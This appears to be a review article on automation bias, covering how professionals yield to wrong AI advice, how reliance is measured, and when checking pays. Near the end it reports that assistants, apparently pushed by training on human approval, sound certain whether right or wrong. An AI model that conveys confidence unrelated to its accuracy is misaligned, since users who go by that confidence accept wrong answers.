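# Why professionals yield to confident and accommodating AI assistants, and how they respond to refusals

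## What yielding to an assistant means and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks. People who consult one at work sometimes accept wrong answers, including ones they knew enough to correct. Psychologists studied this kind of yielding in pilots using cockpit computers decades before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. The measures come largely from separate experiments on how people take advice from one another. Both the vocabulary and the measures also apply when an assistant refuses a request, since the user then has to judge whether the refusal is sound.

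*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong AI advice. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches of stained tissue, half of them under a time limit. They made their estimates first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each patch. Reversals from a correct estimate to a wrong one after wrong AI advice occurred at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review had reported for other medical specialties. On the whole, the experts still did better with the AI system than without it.

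The system in that experiment produced only a number, which makes it an easier case to start with. A conversational assistant also has a tone, gives reasons and can agree with its user, all of which may affect how readily people accept its answers.

### Automation bias and its two errors

The pathologist's mistake is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpits" (flight decks with computer displays) fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a substitute for looking for and thinking through the evidence themselves. By this definition, a pilot who follows the computer's warning without checking the gauges shows automation bias even when the computer is right, while a pilot who checks them first does not.

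*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on five further studies, describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. For example, a lawyer who asks an assistant to list the risks in a contract makes an error of omission if the list leaves out a dangerous clause and the lawyer never reads that clause. If the assistant invents a precedent and the lawyer cites it in court, the lawyer makes an error of commission.

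Researchers have to measure omission and commission errors differently. People can miss an event with or without an automated aid, so Skitka compared how often they missed the same events in both conditions. Commission errors can't be compared this way, because people can only follow an aid when they have one. Identifying these errors also requires a clear right answer. Skitka told participants that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so it was clear that they should follow the gauges when the two conflicted. Professionals who use a chat assistant rarely have such a reliable source to check it against, which makes their errors harder to classify.

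Asking people afterwards whether they checked does not solve the problem. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had not been present. *Stuck on Suggestions* and most other recent work therefore measure the bias by what people do with the advice. People skip the check largely for reasons of attention and effort.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

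*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust from reliance, following a 2004 paper by Lee and See on automation. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the observable act of following the agent. Either can occur without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser but still accept the adviser's plan as the best on offer, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

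*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said in a questionnaire they would rely on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A survey in which professionals describe themselves as sceptical of AI is thus weak evidence that they reject its mistakes.

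People can trust automation too little as well as too much. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms misuse, for over-reliance on automation, and disuse, for failing to use it where it would help. Lee and See counted both as inappropriate reliance and held that trust should match what the automation can do, a match researchers call calibration. Users over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short.

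An assistant's capability varies from case to case. Suppose it answers 90% of tax questions correctly, but only half of those about a rule that changed last month. A user who gives every answer 90% credence is right about the average but will accept far too many wrong answers about the new rule. Users can do better only if the assistant's mistakes follow a pattern they can learn. Schemmer and colleagues call such mistakes systematic errors and distinguish them from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all the errors were random, judging case by case would not help, and the best policy for accuracy alone would be to always follow the system if it is better than the user on average, and never if it is worse.

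### Arguments and cues

In persuasion research from the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and separately Shelly Chaiken, proposed that people come to agree with a message in two ways. They may work through the arguments and accept the conclusion if the arguments hold up, which Petty and Cacioppo called the central route and Chaiken called systematic processing. Or they may rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise, a confident manner or the length of the reply, and leave the arguments mostly unexamined. Petty and Cacioppo called this the peripheral route, and Chaiken called it heuristic processing. In both theories, people examine the arguments more closely when the question matters to them and when they have the time and knowledge to do so. Chaiken allowed that both kinds of processing may happen at once.

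Two accountants might ask an assistant whether a client can deduct an expense. One reads the rule quoted in the reply and checks its conditions, while the other relies on the reply being fluent, citing a section number and containing no hedges. An observer can tell them apart only when the answer is wrong, because when it is right both reach the same conclusion. Experiments separate the two behaviors by changing the manner of a message while keeping its content the same, or by making the content wrong while keeping the manner the same.

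Relying on cues is often sensible, and people have to do it with each other because nobody can check everything. A colleague who sounds sure usually has some reason to be. Relying on a cue becomes a problem when the cue is no longer connected to quality.

An explanation can work as a cue even though it looks like an argument. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations with AI advice tended to believe those that sounded plausible, without looking closely at whether they were accurate or even consistent. Agreement may have a similar effect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work in which people scrutinised an AI system's reasoning less when they already agreed with its conclusion. Neither finding directly tests the two-route theories, which were developed with human speakers in mind. Applying those theories to assistants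 is a reasonable extension of them.

### The judge-and-advice experiment

In the standard experiment on whether people yield to advice, a participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and answers again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who makes the final decision. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant whose final answer matches the advice had given way or had agreed all along. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this difference also matters ethically. A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of an AI system is in a different position from one who would have got it wrong anyway.

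When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 70%. The doctor has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

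The weight contains no information about who was right. If the patient's true risk was 75%, the doctor in the example cut an error of 35 points to 5. If the true risk was 45%, the same move raised an error of 5 points to 25. A high weight is a fault only if the advice did not deserve it, and there is a standard result about how much it deserves. When two estimates are independent and neither leans consistently too high or too low, the most accurate average weights each by the inverse of its error variance:

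best weight on advice = (variance of own errors) / (variance of own errors + variance of the advice's errors)

This gives 0.5 when the two estimates are equally good. If the doctor's typical error is twice the system's, it gives 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the doctor who moved by 0.75 moved slightly too little.

By this standard, people usually move too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found an average shift of about 30%, and a study that found a shift of about 54% among general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system. In their own data, the AI estimate influenced the experts' final figures almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did, and more so under time pressure. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been given, but that seems premature, because near-equal weighting is about what they themselves describe as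 rational for well-meant, independent advice. The 7% of reversals in their experiment are stronger evidence of a problem, because in those cases the advice is known to have done harm.

The measure also has technical weaknesses. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, negative when people move away from the advice, and greater than 1 when they overshoot it. Many researchers clip such values to fit between 0 and 1, which can distort the average. An alternative formula divides the size of the shift by the sum of the shift and the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether people moved toward the advice or away from it. If the doctor starts at 40 and hears 80, a final answer of 50 scores 10/(10 + 30), and a final answer of 20 scores 20/(20 + 60). Both equal 0.25, although the second answer moved away from the advice.

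Writing down a first answer may change how people treat the advice, and most users of a chat assistant never write one down. Fogliato and colleagues tested something close to this by asking participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI recommendation, while others saw it at once, and the two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that the best score participants could have reached differed between the two groups. The groups may therefore have differed in how well they used the information they had, despite their similar accuracy.

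### Telling good reliance from bad

Many professional questions have answers that are right or wrong rather than numerical, and Schemmer and colleagues built their measures for these. They exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the assistant or on their own judgment. Four outcomes remain. The last column gives invented counts for a user who disagreed with an assistant 50 times.

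| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. This user switches in 24 of 30 such cases, or 0.80. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. This user does so in 8 of 20 cases, or 0.40. The user therefore usually gives up their first answer when the advice differs, even if that answer was right.

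The two figures need to be read together. Someone who always follows the assistant scores 1 and 0, someone who never does scores 0 and 1, and someone who decides by coin toss scores about 0.5 on each. Each pair adds up to about 1, and none of these people can tell good advice from bad. The user in the table has a total of 1.20, having given way in 80% of disagreements when the advice was right and in 60% when it was wrong. That difference of 20 points is the full extent to which the user distinguished good advice from bad.

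The reported rate also depends on the denominator. If the 12 harmful reversals came from 200 judgements, a paper could report a rate of 6%. The rate is 60% if the paper counts only the 20 cases in which a harmful reversal was possible. Both are correct, so anyone comparing studies first has to check which rate each one reports.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 online participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Participants without explanations switched rightly in 29.6% of cases and held rightly in 71.9%. They therefore gave way almost as often when the advice was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), which suggests that they hardly distinguished between the two and mostly preferred their own first answer. Schemmer and colleagues, however, take the 71.9% as a sign that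 people could pick out wrong advice. A second group, who saw the words that had influenced the AI system highlighted, switched rightly in 38.9% of cases and held rightly in 69.5%. The gap between giving way to right and to wrong advice was about 8 points in this group, a modest improvement, and the rise in right switching only just reached statistical significance. Average trust in the system was practically the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change.

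Other experiments show how a single score can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised right switching compared with explanations that only highlighted influential features, but lowered right holding compared with no explanation. Both effects were very uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with people following the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Someone who measured only right switching would have considered the examples a success.

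In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that they helped participants tell the two apart. When a system is right more often than it is wrong, accepting its advice more often, regardless of whether it is right, is enough to raise the overall rate.

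Researchers have not agreed on terms for describing reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, compares the competing terms. For example, when a person starts out wrong and then follows correct advice, this is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review also finds little research on whether the measures agree with one another or remain valid across fields.

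### When following wrong advice is reasonable

All these counts depend on knowing afterwards who was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is an unfair way to judge a decision. Suppose an AI system gives the same recommendation on two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual count, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the officer could not have told the two cases apart. In another example, a person who is right 60% of the time has an adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person follows the adviser when it is wrong, the count records over-reliance, even though ignoring the advice would have been foolish.

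They call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance and propose a strategy-graded one, under which following advice is appropriate when the adviser could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. This requires judging each case rather than always deferring to the better performer. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but tends to fail on snow, so an experienced photographer who overrides it only on ski slopes is relying on it well. The standard also shifts the debate to what the person could have known, which an experiment has to establish.

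Guo and colleagues use statistical decision theory to separate how often people follow an AI system's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in earlier findings. Teams of a person and an AI system often score lower than the system alone, which suggests that people follow its advice too little. But outcome counts from the same experiments show that the largest losses come from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

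Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI system. They then calculate what an ideally rational decision-maker would achieve in the same experiment, someone who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the advice, and picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off. That score is the benchmark. The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the person or always following the system. Between the two lies everything that good judgement could add. A third score belongs to a rational decision-maker who has to follow the advice exactly as often as the real participant did, but may choose the best occasions for it. The participant's shortfall then splits in two:

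reliance loss = (benchmark − score at the participant's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (score at the participant's reliance level − participant's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The 50 disagreements in the table illustrate the calculation, with one point for each correct answer. Always following the assistant earns 30 points, which is the baseline. If we assume for now that a perfect reader of the evidence could get every case right, the benchmark is 50, which is 20 points above the baseline. The user followed the assistant 36 times, 24 times rightly and 12 times wrongly, and scored 24 + 8 = 32. A rational person who had to follow it 36 times would accept all 30 pieces of correct advice and 6 incorrect ones, scoring 30 + 14 = 44. The reliance loss is (50 − 44)/20, or 0.30, and the discrimination loss is (44 − 32)/20, or 0.60. This user follows the assistant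 too often, but twice as much of the loss comes from misjudging when to follow it.

If we drop that assumption and nothing in the cases indicates which pieces of advice are wrong, the benchmark falls to 30. The rational user follows the assistant every time and accepts all 20 wrong answers, so their relative self-reliance is zero even though they did nothing wrong. This answers Fok and Weld's objection, because the framework counts against people only what they would have gained by using the available information better.

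Applying the method to published experiments changes some conclusions. Lai and Tan tested several ways of presenting AI advice on fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues found that simply following the system would have beaten the participants in every condition, and that even perfect judgement could have improved on that very little, so the experiment could hardly show whether people and the system complement each other. Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test, with a system about as accurate as the participants, and suspected that explanations did not help because participants relied on the system too much. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the system more than the ideal amount, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions,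 which a general warning to trust the system less would not have fixed.

The weak point is the estimate of what a person could have known. When there are only a few kinds of case, researchers can count how often the system was right in each. With contracts or patient histories, every case is different, and Guo and colleagues treat the observed data as the complete truth. This gives their rational decision-maker something close to hindsight, which sets the benchmark too high. The benchmark of 50 in the example has the same defect. As a check, they group similar cases and estimate again, which errs on the low side, and they report that their conclusions held.

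## Why people check less than they should

The ideally rational decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework reads everything on the screen without using any time or attention. Real people need both for every check, and when an aid is usually right, most of their checks find no errors. Aviation researchers have explained skipped checks mainly by where people's attention goes. Other researchers treat checking as a choice people make when they think it is worth the effort. Both accounts fit much of the evidence, though they suggest different remedies. Raising the stakes should help someone who decided against checking, but may do little for someone who never noticed there was anything to check.

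### Where attention goes

The main statement of the attention account is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. When a person has several tasks and an aid does one of them reliably, the person's attention moves to the others. If the aid then fails, the person misses the failure because they aren't watching that task. Researchers call this complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey found it where manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency.

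In this account, the person need not have weighed anything up or even think highly of the aid. This differs from ordinary over-trust, and a flight simulation study that Skitka also published in 1999, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, shows the difference fairly clearly.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map and when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an on-screen monitor that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The monitor was correct on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of events the students handled correctly.

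| What the monitor did | Events | Correct with the monitor | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the monitor, participants missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events without it. They also followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although the gauges and map in front of them contradicted each one. Only one participant followed none.

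On a simple count, the monitor was still worth having, since it gained about 11 events and lost about 6. Whether it would be worth having in an aircraft depends on which events those are, and an average doesn't show that.

On average, participants underestimated the monitor's reliability, so overestimating it does not explain these mistakes. The monitor was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, and participants' average estimate for each was about 82%. Someone who believes that an aid misses nearly one event in five has good reason to check the gauges. Beliefs did matter somewhat, since participants who guessed that the monitor gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes this result as though the people who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, but the sign of the correlation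 does not support that reading.

Errors were most closely linked to participants' sense of responsibility. Those who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map were much more likely to follow wrong instructions (0.66) and also missed more events (0.44). They answered these questions after flying, so some may just have been describing what they had done.

The attention account fits the tracking results less well. If the monitor had freed attention for the joystick, participants who had it should have tracked the target better, but they did not do measurably better. They didn't find the session easier either. They may not have put the attention they withdrew from the gauges to good use.

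Inattention also explains missing an event the monitor didn't announce better than it explains following a wrong instruction. When the monitor is silent, people have no reason to look at a gauge, but an instruction names the gauge, and a glance would expose the mistake. Skitka's second experiment suggests that the two errors have partly separate causes. She had 144 students fly the same simulation, alone or in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the monitor. Neither the second crew member nor the prompt reduced either error, and telling people that they must verify instructions had no reliable effect. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them reduced only one of them. Participants who heard this explanation followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. These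 results support Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though reducing one kind of error by about a third is still useful.

### Making people answer for the result

If people check less because they feel the aid has taken over the responsibility, then making them accountable should make them check more. Mosier and colleagues tested this in the glass-cockpit scenarios by making some of the pilots accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. In a later look at the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. This is weaker evidence, because careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable.

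Students responded differently in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told them they would have to justify some aspect of their performance. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

The simplest way to reconcile the two is that professional pilots already expect to answer for a flight, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, while students in a laboratory don't expect to be held responsible. Nobody has tested this directly. If so, holding people accountable would help most where they feel least accountable, such as when a junior employee passes on an assistant's summary that a manager will sign, and telling surgeons or auditors to take responsibility for AI advice may change very little because they already do.

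### When a check is worth its cost

The second account starts from the fact that some checks really are a waste of time. A check pays on average when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the mistake, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake in a tax filing would take 500 minutes to put right, a check takes 10 minutes, and a check finds 80% of mistakes. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 500 = 40 minutes on average and costs 10, so the accountant should check. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves 4 minutes and still costs 10, so the accountant should not. The break-even point is an error rate of 2.5%.

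On this account, skipping a check may not be a bias. The account also predicts that people will check more as soon as checking gets easier, which the attention account does not obviously predict.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested that prediction. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not stop people accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task itself, so people had no reason to check them. In the maze studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI system's answer quick to verify. Explanations that were harder to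 use helped less. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when more money depended on being right.

In the tax example, an explanation that cuts the check from 10 minutes to 3 lowers the break-even error rate from 2.5% to 0.75%, so the accountant should now check even the assistant that is wrong 1% of the time. But explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, where anyone can follow a marked path with a finger and see whether it runs into a wall. An explanation of why a clause is enforceable is harder to check, because the reader may have to do the legal research to find out whether it is sound.

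### What the person checking stands to lose

The loss in the formula has to be the checker's own loss, which is often much smaller than the client's or patient's. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied people whose own loss was close to zero. They paid 2,784 online workers a flat fee to review figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas tables, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each worker saw ten tables and said whether the suggested figure for each was right. The researchers used the first three tables to create a good or a bad first impression. Four of the remaining seven suggestions were wrong.

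Half the workers only had to mark wrong suggestions, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. The abstract reports that this extra work reduced engagement and made people accept more wrong suggestions, but the results themselves are milder. Workers who had to supply corrections flagged fewer suggestions and missed more mistakes, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object, but not less accurate overall.

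The formula needs one change to account for this. If correcting a mistake takes time r, a person who finds one saves only L − r, so checking is worthwhile when p × d × (L − r) > c. With an error rate of 3%, a 10-minute check saves the accountant in the earlier example 12 minutes on average. If correcting each mistake takes 100 minutes, the saving falls to 9.6 minutes and the check is no longer worthwhile. A firm that makes its staff fill in a form each time they overrule an AI system raises r, and should expect staff to overrule the system less often, whether or not the system is right.

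Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but it had no effect. The offer was worth about 7.5 pence to an average worker, which is too little to be a good test of whether stakes matter, and Beck and colleagues say it may have been too small. They also suggest that the workers were already doing their best. The kinds of mistake that workers missed give this some support. They caught 82% of suggestions with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. A bonus would not help a worker who didn't understand the definition. People who are less likely to find a mistake, which means a lower d in the formula, also have less reason to check. If d is 31%, the accountant's break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to about 6.5%.

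Workers' attitudes to AI made more difference than the bonus. Fewer than half the workers had answered a survey about AI, and among those who had, the more sceptical ones caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall. But most of the suggestions that counted were wrong, so suspicious workers were bound to do well. Sceptical workers also rejected more of the correct suggestions, so their scepticism could easily lower their score with an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

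A wider comparison also suggests that people check less when they have little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge. All four studies that found no bias gave domain experts a task from their own field, and where experts on realistic tasks did show bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier work may come from participants who had no incentive to review anything. That may be true, but the experts also knew more about their tasks than the online workers did, and thirteen studies are too few to separate the effect of knowledge from that of incentive.

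### Why a better aid can lead to worse work

If people check only when it seems worth the effort, they will check less as an AI system improves. To test this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave some of them recommendations from an AI system and varied its quality at random. Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on the applications, more often simply accepted its recommendation, and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse system. The result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

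The recruiters with the better system may have been acting sensibly, even though they did worse with better advice. Take two assistants from the tax example, one wrong 3% of the time and the other 2%. With the first, the accountant should check every answer. Checks catch 80% of the mistakes, so only 0.6% of the filings go out wrong. With the second, checking takes more time than it saves, so the accountant should not check, and 2% go out wrong. The better assistant leads to more than three times as many wrong filings, even though the accountant acts sensibly in both cases. The accountant also spends less time with the better assistant, an average of 10 minutes per filing (all of it expected repairs) against 13 with the other (10 for the check and 3 for the mistakes it misses).

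If the mistakes harm the client, and the accountant only has to put effort into the checks, the client has a good reason to object. Dell'Acqua's experiment therefore shows that improving an aid can lower the quality of the finished work, which is worrying, but it doesn't show by itself that the recruiters misjudged how much effort to make.

### Time pressure and the pathologists

Checking is harder to justify when people are in a hurry, because it takes time they need for something else. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology experts a ten-second countdown. They counted an estimate as an error if it fell on the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common kind of genetic test.

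Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the countdown made them more severe, because the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. But each average comes from 19 cases that vary widely, and they did not test the difference, which could easily be due to chance.

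There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI system when time was short. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear that this was a mistake, because the same experts, working alone, were about 13% further from the truth under the countdown. By the rule for averaging two independent estimates, someone who started out as accurate as the AI system and then got that much worse should raise the weight on its advice from 0.50 to about 0.56, which is about as much as the experts raised theirs.

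With the AI system's help, experts' estimates crossed the 25% line from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times, although they were closer to the truth on average. But Rosbach and colleagues did not have anyone repeat the task without the AI system after the two-week gap. People who estimate the same slide twice often give different answers, and an estimate of 24% one week may be 27% two weeks later by chance. Some of the 38 reversals may have happened this way, so 7% is probably too high an estimate of the advice's effect.

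More experienced experts relied on the system less, by about 0.06 on the same scale for each step up in a four-step measure of experience. This result is about reliance in general, so it does not show that they were better at spotting wrong estimates. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experience may also lead people to ignore good estimates.

### Taking the answer without thinking

Most of these experiments involve an aid that produces a number or a short instruction. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a conversational assistant to test whether people think about its answers at all. They gave 1,372 participants puzzles in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. Participants could consult the assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, having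 the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with having no assistant. Participants who used it were also more confident, even when it had misled them.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or reasoning. In a later experiment, they paid participants for each correct answer and gave them immediate feedback. This improved performance, but wrong answers from the assistant still hurt it.

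That result is some evidence against the view that people skip checking only because it takes time and effort. Working out one of these puzzles takes perhaps a minute, and people still followed wrong answers when money depended on it. But the payments were modest, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a participant considered the assistant's reasoning and found it convincing or just copied the answer. The rise in confidence may be more troubling, because a person who feels sure sees no reason to check.

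### The error rate that nobody can see

The formula is hard to apply in practice because it requires p, the error rate, which users don't know for the question in front of them.

Suppose an accountant asks an assistant 100 questions. The assistant correctly answers all 90 about settled rules but gets two of the ten about a recent change wrong. A check takes 10 minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error, and each uncaught error loses the accountant 500 minutes. Based on the average error rate of 2%, a check saves only 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes, so the accountant checks nothing and loses 1,000 minutes to the two errors. Checking all 100 answers would take 1,000 minutes, and missed errors would add 200 on average. Checking only the ten answers about the recent change would take 100 minutes, plus the same 200 for missed errors. At 300 minutes in total, this is by far the best policy,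 provided that the accountant can tell which ten questions are the hard ones.

Experience is a poor guide to how much to check. People who skip a check usually learn of an error much later, if at all, so the mistakes they remember are the ones they looked for. An accountant who has accepted fifty answers without trouble may conclude that the assistant is reliable, even though the only evidence is that nobody has complained yet.

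The accountant can use how sure the assistant sounds to choose which answers to check. This helps if the assistant hedges on the ten hard questions and sounds sure of the rest, but not if it sounds equally sure about all 100. If it hedges on ten of the settled questions and sounds certain about the recent change, the accountant will spend 100 minutes checking answers that were right and still lose 1,000 minutes to the two that were wrong, which is worse than not checking at all.

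## How an assistant that sounds sure wins agreement

An accountant who checks only the answers that sound doubtful is using the assistant's expressed confidence (how sure it sounds) as a guide to accuracy. People judge human advisers the same way. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) called this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

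In three experiments, Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates matched the results reasonably well, while the other was overconfident. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the two always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, but when the first gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the second gave it 80%. Both predicted 18 of 24 stocks correctly. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions, although both advisers had made the same ones.

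Part of this preference may come from how people judge accuracy. When a stock rose, a forecast of 80% was closer to the outcome than one of 65%, so the overconfident adviser looked better on 18 stocks and worse on only six. Sah and colleagues raise this possibility and add that the students seem to have had no financial stake in their choice. In their own experiments, they paid participants for accuracy and used estimates that could be nearly right, and confidence still persuaded people in some conditions.

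### When certainty is evidence

Taking certainty as a sign of knowledge is sensible if the speaker sounds sure more often when right than when wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being right, given a sure tone = odds of being right overall × (chance of sounding sure when right / chance of sounding sure when wrong)

Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure on 80% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 65 would sound sure, and 56 of those (86%) would be right. The other 35 would sound hesitant, and only 14 of those (40%) would be right. Double-checking only the hesitant answers is therefore a good use of effort.

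Suppose an assistant is also right 70% of the time but sounds sure on 95% of its answers, right or wrong. Its confident answers are still right only 70% of the time, because it sounds sure equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. A listener who trusts the assistant's confidence as much as the colleague's will expect 14 of every 100 confident answers to be wrong, when 30 are.

Even among people, confidence is an imperfect sign of accuracy. Sah and colleagues cite some studies in which the two rose together and others in which the link was weak or absent. But people have a reason to match their confidence to their accuracy. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that a speaker who insists on a claim faces more scrutiny if it turns out to be wrong, and that hedging protects the speaker's credibility. An assistant has no reputation at stake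 in a conversation, and training on human approval seems to push it towards sounding certain.

### Measuring the gap

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, giving larger groups more weight.

Say an assistant gives 100 answers. It puts its confidence at 95% on 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It puts its confidence at 70% on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The differences are 15 and 10 points, so

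calibration error = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

or 13 points. Researchers can apply the same sum to a user's confidence in the assistant.

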